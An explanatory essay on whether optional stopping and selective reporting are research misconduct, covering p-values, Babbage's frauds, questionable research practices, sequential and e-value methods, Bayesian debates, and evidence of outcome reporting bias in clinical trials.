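# Are optional stopping and selective reporting research misconduct?

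## The two practices and the meaning of misconduct

Optional stopping and selective reporting are two ways of making a research result look stronger than it is without inventing data. In optional stopping, a researcher decides when to end data collection by looking at the results so far. In selective reporting, a researcher reports some results, measures, runs or studies and omits others because of what they showed. Research misconduct is the most serious category of breach in a code of research integrity, and usually means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Researchers disagree about whether either practice is misconduct. The disagreement now matters outside universities too, because companies that build AI systems test their own systems and decide which results to publish.

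### One study, told three ways

Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether ten minutes of breathing exercises before an exam help students. She recruits forty, has half do the exercises while the other half sit quietly, and records five things: the exam mark, self-rated anxiety, heart rate, that night's sleep, and the mark on another exam a month later. The exercise group does slightly better on the first exam, but chance could easily have produced a gap of that size.

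If she then invented ten more students in the exercise group, all with high marks, she would be committing fabrication, which means making up data or results. Raising some real students' marks from 58 to 68 would instead be falsification, which means changing data or results. In a wider sense, falsification also includes manipulating the research itself or omitting data or results, if the record then misrepresents what the researcher did or found. The legal wording varies between codes, and whether selective reporting counts as falsification depends largely on what "omitting" covers.

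Or she might leave the data unchanged. Heart rate was clearly lower in the exercise group, but the other four measures showed no clear difference. She writes a paper about breathing and heart rate and does not mention the other measures. This is selective reporting, even though every sentence in the paper may be true.

Or she could use optional stopping. She sticks to exam marks but keeps recruiting ten more students and rerunning her test until the difference passes the usual threshold at seventy students. She then reports that she tested seventy students. She leaves out no measurements, but she doesn't tell readers that she checked the result four times and would have continued if the fourth check had missed the threshold. Optional stopping can also mean ending a study early, such as planning for a hundred students and quitting at sixty because the result already looks good.

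### P-values and false positives

The "usual threshold" applies to a number called the p-value. *The ASA Statement on p-Values* (2016), by Ronald Wasserstein and Nicole Lazar for the American Statistical Association, informally defines it as the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, under a specified statistical model. In the psychologist's model, breathing exercises have no effect and chance alone determines which group scores higher.

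RealKM's *Statisticians respond to misuse and misinterpretation of "statistical significance" (p-values) in research* gives an example in which a new treatment competes with an old one in five pairs of cases. If the two are equally good, the new one has an even chance of winning each pair, so the probability that it wins all five is 1/32, or about 0.03. This is the p-value for five wins out of five. The calculation assumes that the treatments are equally good, so the p-value is not the probability that they are, though it is easy to misread it that way.

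Researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value falls below a threshold, by convention 0.05. The false-positive rate, or Type I error rate, is how often a test gives a significant result when there is no effect. With the threshold at 0.05, a psychologist who tested only exercises that have no effect on students would get a significant result about one time in twenty. That figure assumes she runs a single test for each exercise, on an outcome and a number of students that she chose before seeing the data. If she tries five outcomes, or tests after each new batch of students, she has more chances to get a false positive but still computes her p-value as though she had run only one test. P-hacking is the general name for trying analyses or sample sizes until a test gives a significant result, and not disclosing the search.

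Some statisticians would abandon the significance threshold altogether. A 2019 editorial in *The American Statistician* recommended dropping both "p < 0.05" and the phrase "statistically significant". The American Statistical Association's *ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* responded to fears that readers would take the editorial for official policy. The task force defended p-values and significance tests as important tools when researchers apply them properly. Dropping the threshold would not prevent selective reporting, because a researcher who measured five outcomes could still publish only the most flattering one.

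### Unreliable, deceptive, punishable

People who ask whether optional stopping and selective reporting are misconduct tend to conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether the practice makes the result unreliable, whether the report deceives its readers, and whether an institution should punish the person responsible.

The psychologist could openly report that she tested after forty, fifty, sixty and seventy students and made no allowance for the repeated looks. Her evidence would be just as weak, but she would have deceived nobody, and a reader who knows some statistics could discount it. (If she had planned the four looks and adjusted her test for them, a method called a sequential design, the evidence would also be sound.) An assistant who loses a page of results can spoil a study without dishonesty. Conversely, the psychologist who invents ten students may be right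 about breathing exercises. Later studies would then support her conclusion, but she would still have lied about how she reached it.

Decisions about punishment depend on more than the data, including what a committee can prove and how penalties affect honest people. A 22-member panel weighed several of these considerations in *Responsible Science* (1992), a report from the US National Academies. The panel noted that "fraud" usually requires legal proof both of intentional deception and of injury to someone who relied on it. That standard fits research badly, so institutions had adopted the term "misconduct" instead. The panel thought intent was important in judging an accusation, but it is often hard to establish, so they didn't think it was enough to separate serious breaches from lesser ones. They also rejected a catch-all clause in the federal rules of the time, which covered "other serious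 deviations" from accepted practice, because someone might use it against scientists whose methods were merely unorthodox. A committee that accepts this reasoning could conclude that the seventy-student paper misled its readers and still decline to call it misconduct.

### Babbage's four frauds

These practices are much older than the significance test. In *Reflections on the decline of science in England* (1830), Charles Babbage sorted the frauds of scientific observers into hoaxing, forging, trimming and cooking.

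A hoaxer intends the deceit to be discovered eventually, so that those who believed it are ridiculed. Babbage's example was Gioeni, a knight of Malta, who in 1788 described a new family of shellfish, named it after himself and estimated its walking speed. He had found three bones from inside a known mollusc and imagined the rest of the animal. A forger wants a lasting reputation and records observations he never made, which is fabrication in the modern sense. Babbage's example was the Chevalier D'Angos, who claimed to have observed a comet in 1784. The astronomer Encke later found an orbit that gave nearly all the reported positions, if whoever produced them had made one particular mistake with a logarithm.

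Trimming means taking a little off the highest readings and adding it to the lowest, so that the observer seems more precise than he is. This is plainly falsification, because it changes the data, but it leaves the average the same. Babbage therefore thought trimming was perhaps less injurious than cooking, except to the trimmer's character. He already distinguished the damage to the result from the dishonesty of the person.

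Babbage's list of frauds includes "cooking", which is selective reporting under a different name. The cook makes many observations and keeps those that agree. Given a hundred to choose from, Babbage wrote, "the cook must be very unlucky if he cannot pick out fifteen or twenty" that will serve. The cook may also calculate the results with two or three different formulae and use whichever brings them into line, which looks very like the modern habit of trying several analyses. Babbage did allow for ignorance, and thought it unfair to accuse an observer of cooking if he used a star catalogue that happened to suit his results without knowing that others existed.

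Optional stopping is not on Babbage's list. It differs from cooking because the psychologist with seventy students keeps all her observations, while the cook discards some of his. The cook also has a different aim, which is close agreement between readings. The precedent therefore supports treating selective reporting as fraud much better than it supports treating optional stopping that way. Babbage did not propose a tribunal for any of these practices. The penalty he described was loss of reputation. Once scientists found traces of cooking in a man's work, they would disregard everything else he had observed.

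### "Questionable research practices"

Much of what Babbage called cooking now goes by the milder name "questionable research practices". The label is at least twenty years older than the 2012 survey of psychologists that writers often credit for it. In *Bestiary of Questionable Research Practices in Psychology*, Nagy, Hergert and colleagues (2025) traced the earliest definition they knew of to the 1992 panel.

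The National Academies panel distinguished questionable practices from "misconduct in science", which it limited to fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, and from "other misconduct", such as harassment or misuse of funds. It said that questionable practices violate the traditional values of research and may harm the research process. Its examples included poor record-keeping, undeserved authorship, and using inappropriate statistical methods to enhance the significance of findings. The last of these describes the psychologist who kept adding students. The panel excluded "errors" in selecting data from misconduct, but some members wanted to be able to punish selection intended to deceive, and the panel never reached agreement on this.

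The panel held that questionable practices "do not directly damage the integrity of the research process", while conceding that they can affect scientific conclusions. This is hard to accept, because the damage seems direct when a researcher turns a chance fluctuation into a published finding. A later committee used a blunter term, "detrimental research practices", in the National Academies' *Fostering Integrity in Research* (2017).

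Elsherif, in *Questionable Research Practices or Questionable Reporting Practices (QRPs)*, an entry in an open-science glossary, credits John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) with popularising the older label, "questionable research practices". Their paper, *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling*, described these practices as exploiting "the gray area of acceptable practice" and surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists at American universities about ten of them. The ten included both forms of optional stopping, leaving measures or experimental conditions out of a report, and reporting only the studies that "worked". They also included falsifying data, so the label covered both conduct that many colleagues would excuse and conduct that none should.

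John and colleagues also asked those who admitted a practice whether it had been defensible, on a scale from 0 (no) to 2 (yes). The ratings averaged 1.79 for collecting more data after checking for significance, 1.84 for leaving out measures, and 0.16 for falsifying data, though very few people admitted to falsifying data. In a follow-up survey, 504 psychologists rated the same ten practices whether or not they had engaged in them, and the averages by field ranged from only 0.52 to 0.73. Psychologists evidently found the practices much easier to defend in their own work than in general.

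Some of the excuses were good. John and colleagues observed that a researcher who measures the same thing twice may reasonably report one measure if both show the same significant pattern and she cannot easily combine them. But some respondents had a poor excuse, having dropped measures that contradicted the hypothesis to make the paper more coherent. John and colleagues also remarked that removing awkward data points has similar consequences to falsifying data but is easier to justify to oneself. That similarity matters for the reliability of findings, but it leaves open whether the two deserve the same penalty.

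Nagy and colleagues set out to replace this loose usage with an agreed definition. The work began with 37 collaborators at a 2022 conference, and 19 of them, nearly all psychologists, completed it. They defined questionable research practices as ways of producing, maintaining, sharing, analysing or interpreting data that are likely to produce misleading conclusions, typically in the researcher's interest. They excluded random error and anything the researcher's field already prohibits, including fraud, because fraud is "clearly unacceptable and therefore not questionable". During revision they removed every reference to intent, since a person may engage in these practices through ignorance or social pressure. Their list of forty practices includes optional stopping and several kinds of selective reporting.

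Other researchers draw the boundary differently. Nagy and colleagues cite Wigboldus and Dotsch, for whom only the reporting can make an analysis questionable. By their account, the psychologist who openly describes her four looks has done nothing questionable, however weak her evidence. Nagy and colleagues disagree because they think lack of transparency is often, but not always, the defining feature. They also cite Lakens, who defines questionable practices as those that breach the Dutch code of conduct's requirement that non-scientific interests not determine a researcher's methods or analysis. Every questionable practice therefore breaches the code under Lakens's definition, whereas the 2025 definition normally excludes a practice once the field prohibits it.

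The 2025 definition works well enough for a catalogue, but it cannot settle what a field ought to prohibit, because it depends on what the field already prohibits. If the psychologist's field forbade undisclosed optional stopping next year, an identical paper written after that would be a violation instead of a questionable practice, even though it had the same seventy students, the same four tests and the same effect on its readers. It is therefore circular to argue that universities should not treat optional stopping as misconduct because it is only a questionable research practice. Under this definition, the label means little more than that the practice is likely to mislead and that nobody has prohibited it yet.

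## When a flexible stopping rule distorts a result

The psychologist who stopped at seventy students had more than a one-in-twenty chance of a false positive, and that chance rose with the number of times she was prepared to check her results. Some statistical methods correct for the extra checks, and a few let a researcher stop whenever she likes. Some statisticians also think her stopping rule has no bearing on the evidence, so a committee that wants to condemn optional stopping needs to say exactly what was wrong with it.

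### How repeated tests raise the false-positive rate

The earlier example of two equally good treatments, compared in pairs of cases, shows the effect. A researcher who hopes to show that the new treatment is better tests after five pairs, when only five wins would be significant. If she gets fewer, she adds three pairs and tests all eight together. Seven or eight wins would now be significant. In a study with a fixed size of eight pairs, the chance of seven or more wins is 9/256, or 3.5%.

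Each test has a false-positive rate under 5%, but she will announce a finding if either succeeds. On average, the new treatment wins all of the first five pairs in 8 of every 256 such studies. In another 5, it wins four of the first five, which is not enough to pass the first test, and then wins all three extra pairs. The total is 13 in 256, or 5.1%. If she adds a third test at eleven pairs, where she needs nine wins, the rate reaches 6.3%.

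The false-positive rate rises because the researcher tests again after a near miss but stops after an early success. Half of the studies that open with five straight wins would no longer be significant if they continued to eight pairs, but nobody finds out because they stopped at five. The same effect can occur outside medicine, such as when researchers repeatedly run a test on an AI model.

In 1969 Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how fast the false-positive rate climbs with repeated testing for several kinds of data. They found that it becomes noticeably high after only a few tests. For normally distributed measurements, tested at the 5% level after each equal batch, the rate is about 8% with two tests, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 37% with a hundred. Two tests give 8% rather than nearly 10% because the second test reuses the data from the first. R-bloggers' *Weekend at Bernoulli's*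 (2014) reran the 1969 calculations for win-or-lose data with 10,000 simulated studies, and nearly all the results agreed with the originals to the first significant figure. McPherson described the problem to doctors in a two-page note in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1974. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes the note as the first article to set out the main cases in one simple table, including the rate of nearly 20% for ten tests.

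If a researcher sets no limit on the number of tests, the p-value will fall below 0.05 at some point with probability one, even when there is no effect, as de Heide explains in *Optional stopping* (2025). The same is true of any stricter threshold. This happens because old data gradually lose their influence as the sample grows. Once a sample is a hundred times its earlier size, the earlier observations carry only about a tenth of the weight of the new ones in the test. The new test is therefore almost a fresh draw, with its own 5% chance of a false positive. A researcher who keeps collecting data will eventually get one, though it may take a very long time.

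De Heide gives audiences of applied statisticians a more ordinary example. A trial of 70 people gives a p-value of 0.06, and the boss finds money for ten more. Many in the audience would add the ten and compute a new p-value from all 80, which is optional stopping. Testing the new ten separately and combining the two p-values is also invalid, because the ten would not have been added if the first 70 had looked unpromising. De Heide thinks anyone committed to ordinary p-values has no valid way to include the extra ten people.

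### Stopping combined with other choices

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated a researcher who makes several convenient choices at once. They generated 15,000 random datasets with no true effect, starting with 20 observations per group, and counted how often at least one of the permitted analyses was significant.

| What the simulated researcher may do | False positives at p < 0.05 | False positives at p < 0.01 |
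|---|---|---|
| Test, then add 10 observations per group and test again | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Use either of two related outcomes, or their average | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Adjust for gender, or not | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| Run three conditions and report all three or any two | 12.6% | 2.8% |
| Extra look and choice of outcome | 14.4% | 3.3% |
| Extra look, choice of outcome and gender | 30.9% | 8.4% |
| All four | 60.7% | 21.5% |

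Optional stopping does the least harm of the four choices in the table, but the table covers only one extra look at the data. In another simulation, a researcher who began with ten observations per group and tested after every new one, up to fifty per group, got a false positive 22.1% of the time. Simmons and colleagues also simulated the psychologist's procedure of starting with twenty students per group and testing after every five more. If she would have given up at fifty per group, her false-positive rate was 13.3%. Her finding is then weaker evidence than it looks, but it is still some evidence, whereas a finding that comes from all four kinds of flexibility provides very little.

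Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment to show the effects of such flexibility. Twenty undergraduates listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, then gave their dates of birth and their fathers' ages. After adjustment for father's age, those who had heard the Beatles song were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.040). Everything reported about the experiment was true, but the conclusion was impossible because a song cannot change a listener's age.

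Many colleagues of Simmons and his coauthors believed that checking the data early had only a trivial effect on false positives. Simmons and his coauthors proposed that authors should decide on a rule for ending data collection before they begin, and report it. They were not strict about which rule, and would accept "as many observations as we could before the end of the semester," because that date doesn't depend on the results.

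### How to look early and keep the error rate

A researcher can also plan to look at the results and pay for the looks in advance. Suppose the psychologist plans for a hundred students, with a test after every twenty. The crudest safe method is to demand a p-value below 0.01 each time, because five chances of 1% cannot add up to more than 5%. This is stricter than it needs to be, since the tests share data, and she can relax the threshold to about 0.016 at every look. This is Pocock's boundary. An alternative, the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, is extremely strict at the beginning and leaves the final test almost unchanged. The approximate thresholds for a two-sided test are:

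| Students so far | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 40 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 60 | 0.016 | 0.0084 |
| 80 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

Suppose her p-values at the first four looks are 0.30, 0.08, 0.03 and 0.012. Without any adjustment, she would stop at sixty students and announce an effect. Under either boundary, she would continue to eighty, where 0.012 is low enough to stop. If she had instead reached a hundred students with a p-value of 0.03, the result would have been significant under O'Brien–Fleming but not under Pocock. Pocock's boundary makes it easier to stop early but requires a lower p-value at the final look.

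McPherson's 1974 note gave doctors the same kind of correction. For ten looks, he set the threshold at 1.07%, and he wanted the trial's protocol to state the number and timing of the looks in advance. That can be awkward when patients arrive at an unpredictable rate. In 1983 Lan and DeMets offered a more flexible method called alpha spending, where alpha is the permitted false-positive rate. The researcher decides in advance how much of her 5% she may have used by the time any given share of the data is in. If she uses it in proportion to the data, she may have used 1.5% by a look at 30% of the data and 3.5% in total by a look at 70%. She can choose the dates of her looks as she goes, provided she does not base them on the results. Gluud and Thorlund describe two decades of argument among trial statisticians about how best to spend alpha. Regulators in the United States and Europe endorsed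 planned designs of this kind in guidance first published in 1998.

Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, has no fixed number of looks. The researcher names two hypotheses and, after each observation, calculates the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the data are under one than under the other. For the paired treatments, suppose the hypotheses are that the new treatment wins half the time and that it wins three times in four. Each win multiplies the ratio by 0.75/0.5, or 1.5, and each loss multiplies it by 0.25/0.5, or 0.5. To keep false positives to roughly 5% and missed effects to roughly 20%, she declares the new treatment better when the ratio reaches 16 and gives up when it falls to 0.21. She would stop, for example, after seven straight wins or three straight losses from the start. Morton's *Sequential Tests for the Detection of Linkage* adopted the method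 for human genetics, where data arrive in successive small samples, because it needs the fewest observations for a given risk of error.

E-values go further and let the researcher stop at any time, for any reason. An e-value is a number that can't be negative and whose average is at most 1 when there is no effect. The likelihood ratio above is an example. It can be thought of as the money held by a gambler who starts with £1 and bets on the new treatment. Each win multiplies her money by 1.5, and each loss halves it. If the treatments are equally good, the game is fair, because wins and losses are equally likely and the average of 1.5 and 0.5 is 1.

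Ville's inequality limits the chance that she ever reaches £20 to one in twenty, however long she plays. To see why, suppose she goes home as soon as she has £20. No rule for when to leave a fair game like this can give her more than £1 on average. But if she reached £20 more than one time in twenty, her average would be above £1. So a researcher who claims an effect only when her e-value reaches 20 has a false-positive rate of at most 5%, even if she didn't plan when to stop.

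E-values can therefore handle De Heide's trial with the late funding. The researcher multiplies the e-value from the first 70 people by the one from the next ten, much as a gambler stakes her winnings on the next bet. Multiplying two p-values this way would be a mistake. In exchange for this flexibility, the researcher needs more evidence. With this particular bet, she needs eight straight wins to pass 20, whereas the single fixed test needed only five. She must also choose each bet before she sees the data that will decide it.

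### Does the stopping rule change the evidence?

All these corrections assume that the researcher's plan matters. Many Bayesian statisticians, who treat probability as a degree of belief and update it as data arrive, disagree. Suppose twelve pairs of cases produce nine wins for the new treatment and three losses. If the researcher had planned to stop after twelve pairs, the p-value is the chance of nine or more wins out of twelve, which is 0.073. If she had planned to stop at the third loss, it is the chance of at least nine wins before the third loss, which is 0.033, so the same results are significant at the usual 0.05 threshold only under the second plan.

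The likelihood ratio is the same under both plans. The data are 4.8 times as probable if the new treatment wins three times in four as they are if it wins half the time. A stopping rule that depends only on the recorded data multiplies their probability by the same factor under every hypothesis, so the factor cancels out of the ratio. According to the likelihood principle, once we accept a statistical model, all the evidence the data provide about the competing hypotheses is in these relative probabilities, so the stopping rule is irrelevant.

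Edwards, Lindman and Savage argued to psychologists in 1963 that data should be interpreted exactly as if the researcher had planned that sample size from the start. On their view, she may stop because she is tired, has run out of money, or has a casual impression that the data now prove her point. Savage also complained that a sequential design is only what the experimenter intended, and "his intention is locked up inside his head". The philosopher Deborah Mayo retells a joke Bayesians used to tell about this in *Who is allowed to cheat?* (2013), on her blog Error Statistics. A researcher's assistant keeps telephoning to say that the result is significant, then that it isn't, then that it is again, as he learns more about what the experimenter had planned.

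If a researcher keeps collecting data until she reaches p = 0.05 after thousands of observations, a Bayesian may still conclude that there is probably no effect. Lindley (1957), in *A Statistical Paradox*, showed that a result can be significant at the 5% level while the probability that there is no effect is as high as 95%. A formula in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) compares "no effect" with a spread of possible effects centred on zero. When the data only just reach p = 0.05, the odds are about 1.7 to 1 in favour of an effect with 10 observations, 1.5 to 1 against with 100, and about 15 to 1 against with 10,000. A difference that barely reaches significance in an enormous sample must be tiny, and "no effect" predicts tiny differences better than the alternative does.

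Mayo replies that the joke confuses an intention with what the researcher did because of it. Testing repeatedly until something turns up changes the experiment, including how often it would produce an apparent effect when there is none. Her "error-statistical" account judges a claim by whether the test was likely to expose it if it were false, so a study that keeps going until it succeeds is a weak test. In a 2020 post on Error Statistics, she argued that the p-hacker has done a poor job in the case at hand, and not only in terms of long-run averages, because the method would very probably have found some such effect even if none existed.

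The statistician I. J. Good liked to say that a follower of Fisher could cheat with optional stopping and a Bayesian could not. Mayo once replied to him that she also considered it cheating to report the ordinary significance level after many attempts, and that error statisticians forbid it. She asked why the lesson wasn't that "the Bayesian is allowed to cheat", since a Bayesian may ignore the attempts. She recalls that Good said he had never thought of it that way.

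### Can a Bayesian be misled for certain?

Peter Armitage told Savage at a forum in 1959 that if a man stops only when the data have moved far enough from his hypothesis, "thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that". Armitage asked whether a patient researcher could push a Bayesian's conclusions as far as he liked, as he can with a significance test. Savage answered "surely no, under any interpretation".

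Savage was right about ordinary probability distributions but wrong to say "any". Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld examined the question in 1996 under the name "reasoning to a foregone conclusion". With an ordinary distribution, the probability that a Bayesian expects, on average, to give a hypothesis after an experiment must equal her present probability. If she were certain that the probability would go up, that average would be higher than her present probability, which is a contradiction. So nobody can design an experiment that she knows in advance will raise her confidence in a particular hypothesis, though she can still be misled.

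The protection can fail with some idealised priors (a prior is the distribution of belief before the data). A common one is the flat prior, which spreads belief evenly over an infinite range of values, so that the total is infinite instead of 1. With a flat prior on the average of normally distributed data, the Bayesian's 95% interval is the same as the conventional one. A researcher who samples until the interval excludes zero is certain to succeed, even if the true average is zero. Error Statistics quotes Berger and Wolpert, two defenders of the likelihood principle, conceding that such a researcher has got the Bayesian to perceive a difference from zero "and has done so honestly". They maintained that the Bayesian is misled only from a frequentist viewpoint. Their position is consistent, but it won't reassure a reader who wants to know how often such reports are wrong.

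De Heide and Grünwald showed that the problem also occurs with priors that are not infinite. They started from a simulation by Jeffrey Rouder, who had concluded that optional stopping is no problem for Bayesians. Rouder generated half of his data with no effect and half with effects drawn at random from the prior. He stopped each study when the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or the sample reached 25. When the odds favored a hypothesis by 3.5 to 1, it was true about 3.5 times as often as it was false, with or without optional stopping. De Heide and Grünwald obtained the same result.

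They then asked what happens if the true effect is one fixed, reasonable size rather than drawn from the prior. They used the Bayesian version of the common t-test, with a standard prior that psychologists choose largely for convenience. The stated odds were somewhat inaccurate with a fixed sample size and very inaccurate with optional stopping. In studies that stopped early, the stated odds were considerably too strong.

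This matters because few people believe the convenient priors they use. De Heide and Grünwald apply the t-test's prior to a fertiliser for corn that normally grows two metres tall. The prior implies a more than one in twenty chance that the fertiliser adds six metres or more. Some other default priors change with the sample size or the stopping rule, so a researcher who stops early doesn't know which prior she should have used. De Heide and Grünwald conclude that only a Bayesian whose prior expresses beliefs she would bet on can fully ignore the stopping rule. Even her conclusions become more sensitive to the exact prior when she stops optionally.

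Some Bayesian methods do control the error rate that Mayo cares about. If the hypothesis of no effect specifies the chances completely, as "the new treatment wins half the time" does, the Bayes factor against it (a likelihood ratio averaged over the prior) is an e-value. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 to 1 against a true hypothesis is then at most 5%. De Heide and Grünwald note that the guarantee also holds for the usual Bayesian t-test but not for Bayes factors in general. Whether optional stopping harms a Bayesian analysis therefore depends on the analysis, and researchers can't answer the objection just by saying that they used Bayes factors.

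Working Bayesians often take a position between Savage's and Mayo's. Gelman (2018) does not object in principle to collecting data until they look good, but he wrote in a 2014 post that the stopping rule can be ignored only if the model allows for changes over time, and that even then it matters when a researcher checks the model against imaginary repetitions of the study. *Optional stopping in data collection* (Doing Bayesian Data Analysis, 2013) adds that stopping on an extreme value biases the sample towards extreme estimates, whether or not the estimate is Bayesian. Readers therefore have a reason to want to know that a trial stopped early, even if it used a proper stopping boundary.

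### What the offence would be

A committee doesn't have to settle this dispute before it judges the seventy-student paper, because both sides agree that the p-value depends on the stopping rule. Mayo considers this a virtue of p-values, while Savage thought it was a reason to give them up. Barnard (1947) pointed out in *The Meaning of a Significance Level* that a significance level is a probability, so it has no precise meaning until we say which class of possible results it refers to. The psychologist's p-value refers to studies that always stop at seventy students, but her study didn't follow that rule. She can't defend the p-value by appealing to the likelihood principle, because anyone who accepts that principle would not rely on her p-value.

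Looking at the data early is therefore not wrong in itself. Doctors testing a new drug may have a duty to look, since patients could be dying on the worse treatment. The possible offence combines an undisclosed stopping rule with a statistic whose stated meaning depends on that rule. If the psychologist discloses her four looks, readers can discount the p-value. If she hides them but reports a valid e-value, her claim about the error rate is still true. If she hides them and reports an ordinary p-value, she misleads readers about the error rate. At least one integrity case, in Leiden, has already led to a ruling on optional stopping, so the exact wording of the charge matters in practice.

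Readers can seldom work out a study's stopping rule for themselves. In *Distributions of p-values smaller than .05 in psychology*, Hartgerink et al. (2016) examined 258,050 test results from psychology journals, partly to look for a suspicious cluster of p-values just below 0.05. Their simulations showed that optional stopping produces such a cluster when there is no real effect but generally does not when effects are substantial, even if every researcher does it. They concluded that it is difficult to infer much about these practices from published p-values. The person who ran the study usually knows when she looked at the data and why she stopped, and she could easily report both in a sentence.

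A Bayesian who thinks stopping rules are irrelevant would still call some of this conduct deceptive. If the psychologist wrote that she had planned on seventy students all along, she would be lying, whether or not the lie affected the odds. The likelihood principle also applies to all the data, so if she abandoned an unpromising first batch, started again and reported only the second, she would be leaving out observations that belong in the calculation. No Bayesian theory excuses that, and none excuses trying several priors and presenting the most flattering one as her belief before the study.

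The stopping rule can also carry information that the reported data do not. Suppose the researcher stopped because of the students' heart rates, which she left out of the paper. The rule then depends on data the reader doesn't have, so it doesn't cancel out of the Bayesian calculation. Or suppose the later recruits sat the exam in a calmer week, and she stopped when their marks decided the result. A Bayesian would need to know that too, because including the exam week in the model would change the conclusion the reported data support.

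## How omitted results mislead, and how often it happens

The psychologist who published only her heart-rate result used an ordinary stopping rule, but she gave herself five chances of a significant result and told readers about only one. Researchers can gain the same advantage by leaving out a group of participants, changing which outcome counts as the main one, or not publishing a study.

### The arithmetic of several outcomes

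Suppose the breathing exercises do nothing and the five measures are unrelated to each other. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly giving a non-significant result, so the chance that all five do is 0.95^5, or 77%, and the chance of at least one significant result is 23%. With ten measures that chance rises to 40%, and with twenty to about 64%. UK Parliament's *Research integrity* (2018), a report by a committee of MPs, gives the example of a researcher who compares one gene with twenty personality questionnaires.

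A reader who knows about all twenty tests can correct for them. The simplest way is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold of 0.05 by twenty to get 0.0025. It is crude, but it also works for planned looks at the data. If the paper mentions only one questionnaire, with a p-value of 0.03, the reader has no reason to correct anything.

Real outcomes are usually correlated. An anxious student, for example, may also sleep badly and have a fast heartbeat. Correlation lowers the chance of at least one false positive, because false positives then tend to occur together. At the extreme, twenty copies of the same measurement amount to a single test. The figures below assume normally distributed outcomes, two-sided tests at the 5% level, and the same correlation between every pair.

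| Correlation between outcomes | At least one false positive, 5 outcomes | At least one false positive, 20 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 42% |
| 0.8 | 13% | 22% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |

Correlation between outcomes doesn't change the average number of false positives, which is one per twenty tests in every row, but it makes them cluster. Among studies with at least one false positive, the average is about 1.6 when the twenty outcomes are unrelated and about 2.4 when their correlation is 0.5. A researcher who reports only those two or three outcomes can present them as confirming each other, even though the same accident of sampling produced them all.

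### Missing outcomes

Identifying the results that researchers left out requires a list of what they planned to measure. Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2004), in *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials*, got this list from the files of the ethics committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg. They found 274 protocols for randomised trials from 1994–1995 and traced 102 of the trials to journal articles. Together, the protocols and articles contained 3,736 outcomes, with a median of 27 per trial.

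In the median trial, half of the outcomes about whether the treatment worked, and 65% of those about harm, were reported in too little detail to include in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies. Some of these outcomes appeared only as a p-value, and others didn't appear at all. Of the trials that measured whether a treatment worked, 71% had at least one outcome of this kind with no published results.

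Carelessness could explain many of these gaps, so Chan and colleagues checked whether the gaps depended on the results. For outcomes measuring a treatment's benefits, the odds of being fully reported were 2.4 times as high if the result was statistically significant. That corresponds to fully reporting 71% of significant outcomes and 50% of the others. For harms, the odds were 4.7 times as high, but this estimate came from 18 trials, and the true figure could plausibly be between 1.8 and 12.

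Chan and colleagues also asked the researchers whether they had left anything out. Of the 49 who replied, 42 said no, but in all 42 cases the protocol or the article showed that they had. Some researchers later gave reasons for omitting outcomes that measured benefits in 23 trials. The most common were that the result was not significant, that the journal lacked space, and that the outcome had little clinical importance, each cited for seven trials. Only the first is plainly selective reporting, but the other two can also serve as excuses for dropping a disappointing result.

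Trials that drug companies didn't fund also omitted results. Chan and colleagues found no link between the size of the bias and who had paid for the trial. Chan, Krleža-Jerić and colleagues (2004), in *Outcome reporting bias in randomized trials*, repeated the study with trials funded by the Canadian government. According to *A systematic review of comparisons between protocols or registrations and full reports*, they found that 42 of 48 trials had at least one unreported outcome about benefits.

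Omitting results about harms can be especially dangerous. Catalog of Bias' *Reporting biases* describes the first safety analysis of the largest study of Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck. The analysis found a 79% greater risk of death or a serious cardiovascular event in one treatment group than in the other. Merck did not disclose this, and the trial continued.

### Missing groups and participants

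The psychologist could also run a third group that listens to music before the exam, and then report only the two groups that differ. In Simmons and colleagues' simulations, this practice more than doubled the false-positive rate.

Leaving out individual participants can create an apparent effect even in a very large study. Suppose 100 patients take a useless drug and 100 take a placebo, and 50 in each group recover. Twenty patients on the drug stop taking it because of side effects, and none of them recovers. If the researcher analyses only the patients who finished treatment, the drug's recovery rate becomes 50 out of 80, or 63%, against 50% for the placebo. An intention-to-treat analysis avoids this by counting every patient in their originally assigned group. *Evidence for the Selective Reporting of Analyses and Discrepancies in Clinical Trials* gives the switch from a planned intention-to-treat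 analysis to an analysis of compliant patients as an example of a publication departing from its protocol.

Researchers sometimes have good reason to exclude people, for example if one of the psychologist's students slept through the exam. According to the MPs' report, excluding an outlier can be sound and transparent, or it can be a way to turn a non-significant result into a significant one. The final dataset may look the same in both cases.

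### Switched primary outcomes

Medical researchers usually name a primary outcome in advance and judge the treatment mainly by that. They can then measure twenty things without having twenty chances to declare success. If they choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, they do have twenty chances, but the paper still looks as though they had chosen it in advance.

Chan and colleagues found major discrepancies in the primary outcome in 51 (62%) of the 82 trials that had defined one. In 26 trials, the researchers had demoted a planned primary outcome, and in 20 they had omitted one. In others, they had promoted a lesser outcome or introduced a new one. The researchers did not acknowledge a change in any of the articles.

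The changes favoured significant results in 16 trials and non-significant results in 14, and the rest were mixed or unclear, so the 62% does not measure how often researchers cheated. Chan and colleagues suggest that researchers might favour a non-significant result if, for example, they want a drug to show no harm, but they also allow that some protocols were badly written. Their evidence for bias is much stronger for incomplete reporting than for switching.

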